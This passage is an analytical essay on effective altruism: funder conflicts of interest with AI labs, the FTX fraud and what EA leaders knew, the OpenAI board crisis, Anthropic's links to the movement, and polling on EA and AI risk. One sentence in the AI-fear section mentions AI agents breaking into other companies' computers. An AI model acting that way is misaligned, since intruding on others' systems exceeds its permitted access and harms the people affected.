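Open Philanthropy disclosed Karnofsky's personal ties to OpenAI staff when it made its 2017 grant. Readers could take those ties into account, but he still took part in the decision. Recusal would have left it to colleagues without such ties. Recusal works well for one person's marriage or shareholding, but it can't help when an entire grant programme depends on one company's shares.

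METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, has said it doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and computing credits. Refusing payment stops a company from buying a favourable report directly. To guard against indirect influence, an evaluator could publish its donors' large holdings in AI companies and limit the share of its budget that comes from people with a stake in any one of them. Unconditional multi-year grants would also help, because the evaluator could publish an unwelcome finding without losing the funding for next year's salaries.

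### The grant data that would settle it

Researchers could test for bias by comparing donors who own stock in AI companies with similar donors who don't. They would need to know what fraction of each donor's AI-related giving went to groups that want binding limits on AI companies. The invented figures below show a result that would support the critics.

| Donors | Share to such groups before they can sell | Share a year later |
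|---|---|---|
| Employees who keep their shares | 6% | 6% |
| Employees who sell their shares | 6% | 12% |

If the two groups start with the same habits and only the sellers become more willing to fund the company's opponents, that would still not be proof, since some people may sell because they have lost faith in Anthropic. Asking donors why they sold would help, as would checking whether people who sold to buy a house also changed their giving.

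Records of rejected applications would make bias among funders easier to detect. They should show whether campaign groups received less money because they applied less often or had weaker plans. Outside reviewers could score old applications without knowing which had been funded, and researchers could then check whether funders with AI money rejected good campaign proposals more often than other funders did.

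The best way to check an evaluator for donor influence is to compare how it treats different companies. If an evaluator with many Anthropic donors harshly criticises OpenAI for something it excuses at Anthropic, shared beliefs about AI can't easily explain the difference. Reviewers could remove the companies' names from its reports and judge whether similar conduct received similar verdicts.

American donor-advised funds publish the grants they make but not which donor recommended each one, so gifts from Anthropic's staff could be impossible to trace unless the donors or charities disclose them. Most of the money can't move before spring 2027, so funders and evaluators have a few months to publish their current donors and grant decisions. Researchers could then compare these records with later ones to see what changed.

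## How well-known people became the movement's public face

Effective altruism has no leader, so outsiders tend to judge it by the few well-known people who seem to belong to it. Some of them, including Anthropic's founders, have promised to give away fortunes. An earlier example is Sam Bankman-Fried, the movement's most famous donor in 2022, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and said he would give away about 99% of his wealth. He is now serving 25 years in prison for fraud. In December 2026, four years after FTX collapsed, Scharpf (2026) told effective altruists in *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering* that they hadn't invented cost-effective philanthropy. Fortune illustrated her article with a picture of Bankman-Fried.

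### Bankman-Fried's rise and fall

Bankman-Fried was a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and already a utilitarian when he met MacAskill. TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* dates the meeting to 2013, while Torres dates it to 2012. MacAskill persuaded him to earn to give. Bankman-Fried joined the trading firm Jane Street, donated around half his salary, and worked briefly at the Centre for Effective Altruism in late 2017.

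That autumn he started a crypto trading firm, Alameda Research, with Tara Mac Aulay, who had been the Centre's chief executive. The founders planned to give half the profits to the movement's causes. The main backers and nearly all the early staff were effective altruists. Luke Ding, a former currency trader, invested $6 million, and Jaan Tallinn lent the firm $110 million in cryptocurrency. TIME's sources say that raising a similar amount elsewhere would have taken months and come with worse terms.

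Bankman-Fried founded FTX in 2019. Its charitable arm, the Future Fund, gave more than $160 million to effective altruist causes in less than nine months in 2022. About a fifth of that, $33 million, went to organisations connected to MacAskill, who was an unpaid adviser to the fund.

In November 2022, customers rushed to withdraw their deposits and FTX couldn't pay them, because more than $8 billion of their money had gone to Alameda. A year later, a jury convicted Bankman-Fried on seven counts of fraud, conspiracy and money laundering. ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026) reports that he lost his appeal in June 2026, the same week he applied for a presidential pardon.

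Many critics concluded that effective altruism, which tells people to get rich for charity and to judge actions by their results, had produced a thief in Sam Bankman-Fried. Others thought he had never believed any of it and had used charity as cover.

### Belief or cover?

The first explanation starts with Bankman-Fried's attitude to risk. Most people are careful with money because a second million improves their lives less than the first did. Someone who means to give it all away has less reason to be careful, since the second million buys about as many malaria nets as the first. On this reasoning, a donor should take any bet that pays off on average. In a 2022 interview, the economist Tyler Cowen asked him about a game with a 51% chance of doubling the world and a 49% chance of destroying it, and Bankman-Fried seemed willing to keep playing. The table shows how those odds affect a fortune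 staked in full every time.

| Rounds | Chance of having anything left | Fortune if so | Average over all outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 times the original | 1.02 times |
| 5 | 3.5% | 32 times | 1.10 times |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 times | 1.22 times |

The average payoff keeps rising while ruin becomes almost certain. Former colleagues described Bankman-Fried running Alameda in much this spirit, refusing to accept lower returns and wanting to double down.

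Sam Bankman-Fried's appetite for risk doesn't fully explain the theft, which also depended on his view of rules. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda and pleaded guilty to her part in the fraud, testified that he thought rules against lying and stealing had no place in utilitarianism. The Centre for Effective Altruism rejects that view, and MacAskill's old defence of morally controversial careers excluded the worst jobs. But in *Personal reflections on FTX*, MacAskill (2024) admits that he used to emphasise what was distinctive about effective altruism and treated the answer to naive utilitarianism as an afterthought. A young utilitarian could therefore have heard more from the movement about maximising good than about restraint.

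One Forum member, replying to MacAskill, thought the ideology was plainly part of the cause of the FTX fraud. They claimed that effective altruists had committed more than 10% of the largest financial frauds of all time, despite being about a millionth of the world's population. The statistic is weaker than it sounds, because FTX alone would make up 12.5% of a list of the eight largest frauds. A better test would compare effective altruists who run financial firms with other people who run them.

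The best evidence for the theory that Bankman-Fried's altruism was a cover is an exchange he had with the journalist Kelsey Piper days after FTX collapsed, in which he agreed that his talk about ethics was "mostly a front". He later said he had meant corporate social responsibility and the like, rather than malaria nets or preventing pandemics. FTX used his reputation to promote itself. One advertisement showed his photograph and said he was in crypto to make "the biggest global impact for good".

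Yet Bankman-Fried was giving away half his salary years before he had an exchange to advertise, so his giving probably didn't begin as a disguise. He also didn't act alone. Ellison and two other executives, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh, pleaded guilty, and everyone MacAskill had heard from about Singh thought he was kind and honest.

Bankman-Fried probably believed in giving and also found it useful to be known for it, but neither explains how he could misuse so much money without being stopped. MacAskill now puts more weight on how FTX was run, with no functioning board, no risk department and no chief financial officer. These safeguards would have hindered a sincere utilitarian as well as a cynic. The movement contributed most clearly at the beginning, when its members supplied Alameda's money and staff.

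### What MacAskill had heard

In April 2018 four Alameda executives asked Bankman-Fried to resign. In a document prepared for the meeting, they accused him of gross negligence and of misreporting numbers, and wrote that "Sam will lie, and distort the truth for his own gain." He refused, so the four left, along with about half of the firm's 30 employees.

According to TIME, at least three people warned MacAskill about Bankman-Fried in 2018 and 2019. Mac Aulay and others also warned Karnofsky and Nick Beckstead, the philosopher who later ran the Future Fund. None says they reported a specific crime, and none foresaw a fraud on this scale.

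MacAskill continued to promote Bankman-Fried. When Elon Musk was buying Twitter in 2022, MacAskill offered to introduce the two men. Musk asked whether he vouched for Bankman-Fried, and MacAskill replied, "Very much so!" That August, Bankman-Fried hosted a dinner for MacAskill's new book, *What We Owe the Future*, at a vegan restaurant in New York with a $438 tasting menu.

Within days of FTX's bankruptcy, MacAskill wrote in *A personal statement on FTX* that its leaders had more likely than not used customers' deposits to bail out Alameda. Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018* reports that he felt betrayed and said Bankman-Fried had not embodied the movement's morals. He then said very little about FTX in public for nearly a year and a half. He was the movement's best-known advocate, but he was also an adviser to the Future Fund and a trustee of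 Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours. His lawyers advised him to stay silent, and the firm investigating Effective Ventures told him it might resign if he published the post he had drafted.

When MacAskill did explain himself, he said he had heard that Bankman-Fried was reckless and a bad manager. The people who left Alameda expected it to fail. When it did well instead, and well-known investors backed FTX, MacAskill concluded that they had been wrong or that Bankman-Fried had matured. The investor he trusted most on the dispute had kept some money in Alameda, and former critics had traded on FTX or accepted Future Fund grants. Several people who had left or cut their investment in 2018 read a draft of MacAskill's account and told him it was accurate.

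One dissatisfied reader pointed out that the complaints MacAskill remembered were about competence, whereas those in TIME were also about honesty. Another called the critics' return "completely meaningless" as evidence, because FTX had the money. That is a good reason to discount the people who took grants, but a weaker one to discount those who kept their savings on the exchange, since they risked losing them.

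In November 2021, a third reader estimated that FTX's customers had a 10% chance per year of losing their money, though the reader expected the cause to be hackers or bad investments rather than fraud. The reader shared several worries about FTX with someone else, who later forgot most of them. By March 2022 the reader had lowered the estimate to 5%, and later lost some savings in the bankruptcy. The warnings were real, but they were scattered among different people, and nobody was responsible for putting them together.

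Naia Bouscal, a former Alameda engineer, told TIME that MacAskill had "basically threatened" Mac Aulay in late 2018. MacAskill says he doesn't remember threatening anyone. He contacted the person concerned, who agreed that he hadn't meant to intimidate them. He recalls the argument being about something other than Alameda, which one reader found hard to believe.

Torres accuses MacAskill of lying about Bankman-Fried's modest habits. MacAskill had publicly praised him for driving a Corolla when Bankman-Fried was living in a penthouse worth at least $30 million. MacAskill replies that he believed what he said, and that ten people shared the flat, so Bankman-Fried's share was a tiny fraction of his wealth. That makes the flat compatible with giving away 99%, but it also means the car revealed little about him. Torres adds that a whistleblower described a budget of up to $10 million for promoting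 MacAskill's book, and that Effective Ventures bought an $18.5 million manor house near Oxford. Neither has any bearing on whether MacAskill knew about the fraud, but both make it easy to portray a man who gives away half his income as a hypocrite.

### What the inquiries found

Effective Ventures hired the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX. Robinson (2023), in *EV updates*, says the lawyers conducted dozens of interviews, reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents, and found no evidence that anyone at the charity knew of the fraud. The lead investigator, a former federal prosecutor, confirmed this in a comment. He added that FTX's three cooperating executives had testified that only they and Bankman-Fried knew. Effective Ventures also paid the bankruptcy estate $26.8 million, the full amount it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The charity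 did not publish the investigation in full, citing confidentiality and legal privilege.

Britain's charity regulator, the Charity Commission, examined the British half of Effective Ventures. Its *Charity Inquiry* (2024) praises the trustees for acting quickly after FTX collapsed, but says the charity had no formal process for identifying conflicts of interest. Two of its trustees held roles in FTX's charitable work, so it was sometimes unclear whom they were acting for. The charity began requiring new trustees to disclose possible conflicts only in October 2022, a month before FTX failed. The regulator found no evidence that any trustee had acted against the charity's interests.

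These findings clear the charity's staff of knowing about the crime, but they don't settle whether the movement's leaders should have acted on what they heard in 2018. Rebecca Kagan, who had resigned as a trustee over the handling of FTX, wrote in *Quick Update on Leaving the Board of EV* that the investigation was narrow and mostly concerned the charity's legal exposure. She called for an outside inquiry with public results, and wanted someone to make clear who leads effective altruism, if anyone does. In *We need an independent investigation into how EA leadership has handled SBF*, AnonymousEAForumAccount (2024) repeated her call for an inquiry and complained that leaders had barely mentioned Bankman-Fried's early donations to the Centre or his seat on its board, which he gave up in 2019. *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures*, a later account of the charity's actions, accepted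 that some people felt "abandoned, or betrayed" by the movement's leaders.

Effective Ventures decided to break up, making the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours and its other projects separate charities. MacAskill said he would stay off boards for a while. He also said that he was not the movement's leader and didn't think it should have one. But he had come to think that somebody should "own" the job of managing the movement, and that it should be the Centre. A reader replied that the Centre should change its name if it didn't want the job.

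### Ellison's new job

The movement had to deal with FTX again in September 2026, when Chen and Carol (2026) announced in *Caroline Ellison has joined Manifund* that Ellison, who had served her prison sentence, was working for the fundraising body Manifund. She had been there since July under the name "Carol", the name that appears on the post. Austin Chen, who hired her, apologised for what he called a "minor deception" but still thought the pseudonym was justified.

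Chen said he believed in redemption and felt indebted to the Future Fund, which had supported his earlier work. He also praised Ellison's skill with financial systems. She had built a tool that found several wrongly recorded transactions in Manifund's database, worth tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. Ellison said she was deeply sorry for what she had done and understood why some people wouldn't want to work with her.

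One commenter thought most of Chen's reasons were personal and asked whether he had considered anyone else. Another, Cate Hall, said the decision showed "truly terrible judgment" and would damage effective altruist organisations that had no part in it. Crosson (2026), director of the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, wrote on 24 September that the organisation had returned the $28,650 it had raised through Manifund and would take no more money that way.

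A person who has served a sentence has to work somewhere, and Chen makes a decent argument for a second chance, but a job handling donors' money is an odd place to start. One small organisation made that choice, and the others could only object or leave. That distinction didn't help them much. In November, Jacobin ran a photograph of Ellison leaving court above an article about how the whole movement spends its money.

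### Musk's recommendation

In August 2022 Musk recommended *What We Owe the Future* on Twitter, calling it "a close match for my philosophy". He already had links to the movement, having given $10 million for research on AI safety in 2015 and spoken at an effective altruism conference that year. He also shared the longtermists' worry about human extinction, which is one of his reasons for wanting a colony on Mars.

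MacAskill stayed in touch with Musk because Musk had pledged to give away at least half his wealth, which at the time meant more than $100 billion, and MacAskill thought it mattered enormously whether Musk gave it well. MacAskill says he introduced Bankman-Fried to Musk because Bankman-Fried considered Twitter a good investment and had ideas for improving it with a blockchain. MacAskill had no strong view on whether those ideas would work. One reader thought they obviously wouldn't and worried that effective altruists were too easily impressed by technology hype. Torres complains that MacAskill has never said he regrets befriending Musk.

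Journalists took Musk's recommendation of MacAskill's book as a sign of allegiance. Quillette names Musk among the influential people the movement has attracted and refers to "longtermists like Elon Musk". But praising a book didn't commit him to anything, and his later conduct doesn't look much like effective altruism. In early 2025 he led the cost-cutting drive that dismantled USAID, the American aid agency, which had funded a lot of work against malaria and HIV. Musk and MacAskill may well agree that the distant future matters, but they could still disagree about what people owe a child with malaria today.

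### The OpenAI board

On 17 November 2023, fifteen days after the jury convicted Bankman-Fried, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. The board said he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and gave no examples. Nearly all the company's employees threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats.

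The OpenAI board wouldn't elaborate on why it had fired Sam Altman, so other people supplied a motive. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in the company, blamed the directors' "religion" of effective altruism. On this account, two or three believers had staged a coup because they thought Altman was building AI too fast.

Two of the four did have ties to the movement. Helen Toner had worked for Open Philanthropy, the main early funder of her research centre at Georgetown University. She joined the board in 2021, the year Karnofsky left it. Tasha McCauley had been a trustee of Effective Ventures' British charity. Neither of the other two, Quora's chief executive Adam D'Angelo and OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, was known as an effective altruist. The board had six members, including Altman and his ally Greg Brockman, so Toner and McCauley needed both D'Angelo and Sutskever to get a majority.

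Later accounts mostly support the reason the board gave. In 2024 Toner said that the directors had learned about ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman hadn't told them he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had given them inaccurate information about safety procedures. She also said he had tried to push her off the board over a paper she had co-written. Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had prepared a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying, based partly on material from another executive. The law firm WilmerHale, which OpenAI's new board hired, concluded that the dismissal came from a breakdown in trust, not from worries about product safety or the pace of development, and that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. OpenAI published only a summary of that review.

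Some facts fit the coup theory. When executives warned that the company might collapse, Toner reportedly replied that a collapse could be consistent with its mission. Over the weekend after the dismissal, the directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic. Someone who feared advanced AI would find both ideas easier to accept than an ordinary director. But OpenAI's charter put its mission above its investors, so a director didn't need to be an effective altruist to think this way. The movement may have made Toner and McCauley take oversight more seriously, but its influence is a much weaker explanation for why Sutskever, who had worked beside Altman for years, wanted Altman removed.

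### The Amodeis and Karnofsky

Bankman-Fried called himself an effective altruist, but Dario and Daniela Amodei, who run Anthropic, say they aren't effective altruists. In a March 2025 Wired article, Daniela said, "I don't identify with that terminology", and that she thought the term was a bit outdated. Amanda Askell, a philosopher who joined Anthropic early, said she had met effective altruists there but that effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization".

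This annoyed a pseudonymous Forum user, burner2, whose post *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA* (2025) listed Anthropic's links to the movement. Dario had written a guest post for GiveWell's blog and was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge. Askell, MacAskill's ex-wife, was the 67th. Daniela's husband, Karnofsky, had started work at Anthropic two months before the article appeared. All three trustees that burner2 lists for the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust had links to the movement's organisations, and one, Zachary Robinson, ran the Centre for Effective Altruism.

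burner2 accepts that anyone may decline a label. The complaint is that Anthropic's leaders gave a misleading picture of the organisation, probably to protect its image, and that this sits badly with a company that prizes honesty.

One reply is that past contact with effective altruism doesn't make someone a member. A person can promise a tenth of their income to charity at 25 and want nothing to do with the movement at 40. Marrying someone also doesn't mean sharing their opinions.

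That reply answers the question of what Daniela Amodei calls herself, which only she can know. It is a weaker answer to the claims about the company, because several of the links were current. A reader who knew only the quotations in Wired would not have known that the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism helped to choose Anthropic's board. burner2 is right about that, but it doesn't establish whether anyone planned to give that impression. Askell's remark could be true of daily life in the office, where people presumably talk more about Claude than about effective altruism.

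Anthropic's opponents exaggerate in the other direction. According to Curi and Caputo, the memo that circulated in the White House counted both Daniela and Dario among the movement's builders and called their family ties "The Anthropic knot". Signing a pledge early and advising a funder are real connections, but they don't amount to building a movement. The memo also mentioned Bankman-Fried without connecting him to its other complaints, although FTX's early stake in Anthropic is a real link.

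Karnofsky's ties matter most for how Anthropic behaves, because he led the rewriting of its safety policy. A critic can ask who checks his judgement without deciding whether he is an effective altruist.

### Who counts as an effective altruist

With no membership list, people can choose whichever test gives the answer they want.

| | Describes himself or herself as one | Has worked for its organisations or taken its pledge | Has publicly endorsed its ideas |
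|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Bankman-Fried | Yes, before the collapse | Yes | Yes |
| Dario Amodei | No | Yes | Some of them |
| Holly Elmore | Not any more | Yes | Some of them |
| Elon Musk | No | No | Yes, in praising one book |

Critics usually prefer the last column, which includes all four. It would also include many people who like the idea of giving to good charities but have never been to a meeting. Torres counts Dario Amodei "among the very first EAs" and treats his denials as irrelevant.

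After a scandal, supporters tend to adopt a narrower test of who represents the movement. One Forum member advised effective altruists to separate Bankman-Fried from the movement in every public statement and to present the movement as one of his victims. Another replied that repeating this wouldn't make outsiders believe it. The second member was surely right, since MacAskill had described himself in 2022 as "remarkably aligned with Sam", and organisations that gladly associated themselves with a donor while he was giving them millions can't easily disown him afterwards.

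It is fair to complain of guilt by association when the association does not help explain what happened. The people who backed Alameda helped Bankman-Fried get started, so any account of FTX should include their role. A nurse who gives a tenth of their salary to GiveWell's charities had no part in FTX, and neither did Toner, though many people conflated the FTX and OpenAI scandals because they happened so close together.

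Dropping the effective altruism label is sensible for an individual but bad for everyone else in the movement. MacAskill says FTX gave people "an enormous stick to hit EA with", and that many have wanted to distance themselves since. Each respectable person who drops the label makes the notorious ones a larger share of the effective altruists outsiders see. Those who drop it but keep their old friends and funders also give critics a reason to distrust denials, and so to apply the label more widely. Thousands of people have taken the movement's best-known pledge, but hardly any of them will get news coverage for it.

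## What the public knows and thinks of effective altruism

People who drop the effective altruism label because of its reputation may be overestimating how many outsiders recognise it. In early 2025, about 12% of American adults said they had heard of effective altruism, but only 1% or 2% could give a rough idea of what it was. These figures come from a survey of about 5,600 people by Rethink Priorities, which also runs the survey of the movement's members. Its ties to the movement give it a reason to want favourable results, but its findings on this question have mostly been unfavourable.

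### Counting the people who have heard of it

Polls produce much higher figures when they only ask people whether they have heard of effective altruism, without checking whether they know what it is. In October 2023 the polling company YouGov (2023) reported that 22% of Americans were familiar with effective altruism. Rethink Priorities polled the public in the same week and found that 16% claimed to have heard of it but only about 3% seemed to know what it was. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?* concludes that YouGov's figure was "exceptionally unlikely to be true".

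YouGov asked people "Are you familiar with effective altruism?" and accepted their answers. Rethink Priorities' *How many people have heard of effective altruism?* reports an April 2022 survey of 6,130 people, who first ticked every term they recognised on a long list of mostly unrelated ones. Those who ticked effective altruism then explained it in their own words, and researchers sorted the explanations by hand. An explanation met the strict standard if hardly anyone could have written it without having come across the movement, for example because it mentioned Peter Singer. Vaguer explanations that were broadly right met a looser standard.

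| Date and method | Say they have heard of it | Can explain it (loose standard) | Can explain it (strict standard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022, list of terms | 19% | 6.7% | 2.6% |
| November 2022, direct question | 28% | Not asked | Not asked |
| October 2023, list of terms | 16% | 3% | About 1% |
| October 2023, direct question | 22% | Not asked | Not asked |
| February–April 2025, list of terms | 12% | 1–2% | Under 1% |

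The tests of awareness became stricter over the period the table covers, so the lower later figures may not mean that fewer people know about effective altruism. In 2022, everyone who ticked the term had to explain it. By 2025, only people who said they had at least a basic understanding were asked to explain it, and the researchers excluded definitions copied from the internet. Rethink Priorities found no reliable change between its 2024 and 2025 rounds, which used the same method.

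Raw survey figures overstate public awareness of effective altruism, mainly because the words "effective" and "altruism" are familiar. In 2025, 8% of respondents claimed to have heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", a term the researchers had made up, while only 5% claimed to have heard of longtermism. Few of these people were probably lying, but they don't want to look ignorant, and a phrase made of ordinary words sounds like something they might have read about. Yes-or-no questions inflate the figures further, because some people tend to say yes to whatever a pollster asks.

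Asking people to explain effective altruism doesn't catch everyone who falsely claims to know it, because many can work out that it has something to do with helping others effectively, and some seem to have looked it up. In the 2022 survey, 10.4% of those who met the strict standard also claimed to know "gastronomic realism", a very obscure philosophical term, compared with 2.8% of the whole sample. Discounting everyone who claimed to know that term would lower the estimates by about a tenth. Some people who had read about the movement will have forgotten what it was, which lowers the estimates, but Rethink Priorities thinks they are more likely to be too high than too low.

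Knowledge of the movement is concentrated in the groups it recruits from. In 2025 men were two to three times as likely as women to know about it, and awareness was highest among people aged 25 to 45 and rose with income and education. Students at leading universities were also more likely to have heard of it than other students. Effective altruists who spend their time among such people could easily overestimate how many people have an opinion about them.

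### Whether Bankman-Fried changed the public's mind

In 2025 about 20% of Americans said they had heard of Sam Bankman-Fried and 18% said they had heard of Sam Altman. One or two percent said they had heard of MacAskill, about the same as for a person the researchers had invented. Even allowing for people who falsely claimed to recognize a name, far more people know of Bankman-Fried than could describe the movement he supported. Most people who knew of him had no opinion of effective altruism that his crimes could have changed.

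In YouGov's polls, approval of the idea of effective altruism did not fall between FTX's bankruptcy and Sam Bankman-Fried's trial. Both polls defined effective altruism as "a philosophy that advocates using evidence and reasoning" to do the most good possible with given resources. In *Cryptocurrency, Charity, and Wealth* (2022), a poll of 1,000 people held days after the bankruptcy, 61% approved of this philosophy, 15% disapproved and the rest weren't sure. In October 2023, as the trial began, 67% approved.

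Bankman-Fried's own reputation got worse over the same period. The share of Americans with an unfavourable view of him rose from 26% in November 2022 to 36% in YouGov's December poll and 37% in October 2023. YouGov's article on the October poll gives 37% as his favourable rating, but it also says opinions of him had worsened, so it presumably swapped the favourable and unfavourable figures.

Approval of the idea therefore held up as its most famous supporter, Sam Bankman-Fried, was disgraced, though the rise from 61% to 67% is barely larger than chance could produce. The first poll also came after FTX collapsed, so it can't show what people thought before. And people who approve of a one-sentence definition may not know that Bankman-Fried had anything to do with effective altruism.

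Few students seem to have associated effective altruism with FTX either. *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?*, a Forum post from 2023, describes a campus survey that Rethink Priorities ran in the months after the bankruptcy. Of the 233 students who had come across effective altruism, only 13 mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried when asked what it was or where they had heard of it. A reader pointed out that students could think less of the movement because of FTX without mentioning it, and that asking whether they had any concerns would have been better.

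There is more sign of damage among people who know about both FTX and effective altruism. In the 2025 survey, people who met the strict standard gave the movement an average rating of 4.4 if they had heard of FTX and 5.6 if they hadn't. The scandal may well explain this gap, but people who follow business news may also be more suspicious of billionaires' charity in general, and the survey didn't interview the same people before and after the collapse.

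The collapse of FTX did its clearest damage inside the movement. In a December 2022 survey of 951 members, 43% reported lower satisfaction with effective altruism after the collapse than before it, and 4% reported higher satisfaction. Over 30% said they had substantially lost trust in the movement's leaders or public figures.

National surveys are also a poor guide to the views of the outsiders whose opinions matter most to the movement, such as congressional staff, wealthy donors and AI researchers, because a random sample of 5,600 Americans would include very few of them. One reader of the Forum post suspected that people in those circles thought much worse of the movement than its members or the public did, and asked whether anyone planned to survey them. The post's writer knew of no such plans. Critics who say that Bankman-Fried ruined the movement's reputation could therefore be right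 about Washington or San Francisco even if they are wrong about the country as a whole.

These surveys may also be out of date. Scharpf notes that Netflix released *The Altruists*, a drama about Bankman-Fried and Caroline Ellison, on 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading. The share of Americans who recognised Bankman-Fried's name had been falling by 2025, but a television series can introduce the story to people who never read about the trial, and this one's title echoes the movement's name.

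### What majority support means

Singer wrote in October 2026 that the movement "enjoys majority support among those who are familiar with its tenets". He cited *The Economist*'s article "How effective altruism conquered the world" but didn't name the pollster or give the sample size or the question's wording, which leaves his claim ambiguous.

He may mean people who already knew about effective altruism. The 2025 survey supports that reading, since 65–70% of people who could explain the movement liked it and 20–28% disliked it. But they were only one or two percent of the 5,600 people surveyed, or about 55 to 110 people, so the margin of error is roughly 9 to 12 points either way. Even a favourable majority of this group is only about 1% of American adults.

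Alternatively, the pollster may have described the tenets before asking people what they thought of them. Earlier polls that did this also found majority approval. YouGov reported that 81% of people who said they had heard of effective altruism approved of it, but both possibilities apply to that result. Most of those people probably hadn't heard of the movement, and all of them had just read YouGov's flattering definition.

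Singer contrasts the movement's support with President Trump's approval rating, which he gives as −26%. The two figures aren't comparable, because Trump's rating is the percentage of people who approve of him minus the percentage who disapprove, and nearly everyone has heard of him, while almost nobody outside the movement has had reason to form a view of effective altruism.

The way effective altruism is described can easily change people's answers. YouGov's definition mentioned little beyond using evidence and doing good, which hardly anyone objects to. Rethink Priorities gave a longer description to people who had not heard of effective altruism. It used finding the most cost-effective charities as an example and listed the movement's main causes as global poverty, factory farming and long-term dangers, with AI mentioned last. About 57% responded positively, 36% were neutral and 7% were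 negative.

Fewer people were negative than in YouGov's polls, but Rethink Priorities asked how they felt instead of whether they approved. It's also unclear from the results how many of the 57% liked the work on AI, because someone could be pleased about malaria charities and barely notice the mention of AI at the end.

A hostile pollster could instead describe effective altruists as people who would help strangers abroad before their own neighbours. Many effective altruists would accept that as a fair account of some of their choices, but the description would probably get far less support. A good way to measure the effect of the wording would be to show each description to a random half of the sample and compare the levels of support.

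In 2025, 67% of Democrats but only 50% of Republicans responded positively to even the friendly description. Support had fallen slightly since the 2024 round, most among Republicans, older people and those with less education. The decline came more than a year before officials began attacking effective altruism by name. One possible cause is that the administration was dismantling the American aid agency during the survey, which may have made helping poor countries seem more partisan, but the survey doesn't test that explanation.

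### The attacks and the fear of AI

In September 2026 the Trump administration attacked effective altruism for spreading fear about AI. Forlini reported that hostility to AI seemed to have grown since the campaign began, and cited a *Politico* poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. The poll can't show that the campaign failed or backfired.

Public First's poll finding that most Americans see a real risk of AI destroying humanity is hard to explain as a reaction to Trump calling fears of an AI takeover a hoax. The Russian state news agency Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026) reported that the poll ran online from 13 to 15 September. Trump made the remark on the 14th, so some people had already answered and the rest had at most a day or so to hear about it. Respondents had had longer to hear the warnings from inside the industry, including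 Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on the 8th. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) linked the poll to those warnings, which is a more natural explanation.

A single poll also can't show an increase over time. Earlier surveys show that Americans were turning against AI well before September. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% in April 2025. Gallup (2026) found that Americans, especially young adults, had become less positive about AI in 2026, after two years of becoming more positive. The polls taken after the campaign began asked different questions, so we can't tell from them whether the trend sped up. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% were concerned about a possible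 threat to human survival, but people can be concerned about a possible threat without seeing even a moderate risk of destruction.

National averages could also hide a successful campaign. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely changed, going from 45% to 44%. If liberals, moderates and conservatives each made up a third of the public, and concern rose by nine points among liberals, fell by six among conservatives and stayed the same among moderates, the national figure would still rise by one point. The administration might be quite content with that, especially if its main aim was to stop Republican lawmakers from supporting regulation.

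It is also impossible to observe how worried people would have been without the campaign. Concern might have risen faster without it after AI agents broke into other companies' computers. An experiment could address this by showing the post "Americanism, not effective altruism" to a random half of a sample and then asking everyone about AI. The same survey could ask whether people had already heard of effective altruism, to test whether the attacks had mainly made it better known. Zachary Robinson told AFP that "people are curious to learn about us now" and, according to eNCA, pointed to attendance at a movement conference in New York. That attendance suggests enthusiasm among people already interested, but is little evidence of what everyone else thinks.

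Polls show that the administration was arguing against a widely held view. In a Public First poll reported by Sputnik, 48% wanted to pause work on more advanced AI and 31% wanted to continue. Somewhat more people would also let the United States fall behind other countries for the sake of safety (43%) than take risks to stay ahead (37%). A survey reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) found concern in both parties. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most people want to slow AI development but not stop it, which would put them closer to Amodei's position than to Elmore's.

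Most people who fear AI couldn't say what effective altruism is, so sharing the movement's concerns doesn't mean they support it. Sacks's claim that the movement's money frightened the public could still be true, since newspaper readers can absorb an argument without knowing who paid the reporter's salary. But some of the public's fears don't fit his account well. The computer scientist Brian O'Neill, commenting on the September Quinnipiac poll, said Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. CBS News also found that people worried about losing their jobs, a concern few of the movement's grants have addressed.

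### Whether the damage spread to other giving

In its 2024 survey, Rethink Priorities found that 54% of American adults had given to charity in the past year, but only 2% of those donors, or about 1% of all adults, had used a recognised charity evaluator. Because so few people gave on the basis of evidence to begin with, it would be hard to tell from a national survey whether the movement's troubles had put people off doing so.

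Public recognition of the organisations has not obviously collapsed. Between 2022 and 2025, the share of people who said they had heard of GiveWell fell from 7.8% to 6%, and the share for Giving What We Can fell from 4.1% to under 3%. Open Philanthropy stayed at about 4%. Respondents' claims were not checked and the surveys used somewhat different methods, so such small changes mean little. By comparison, 63% said they had heard of Doctors Without Borders.

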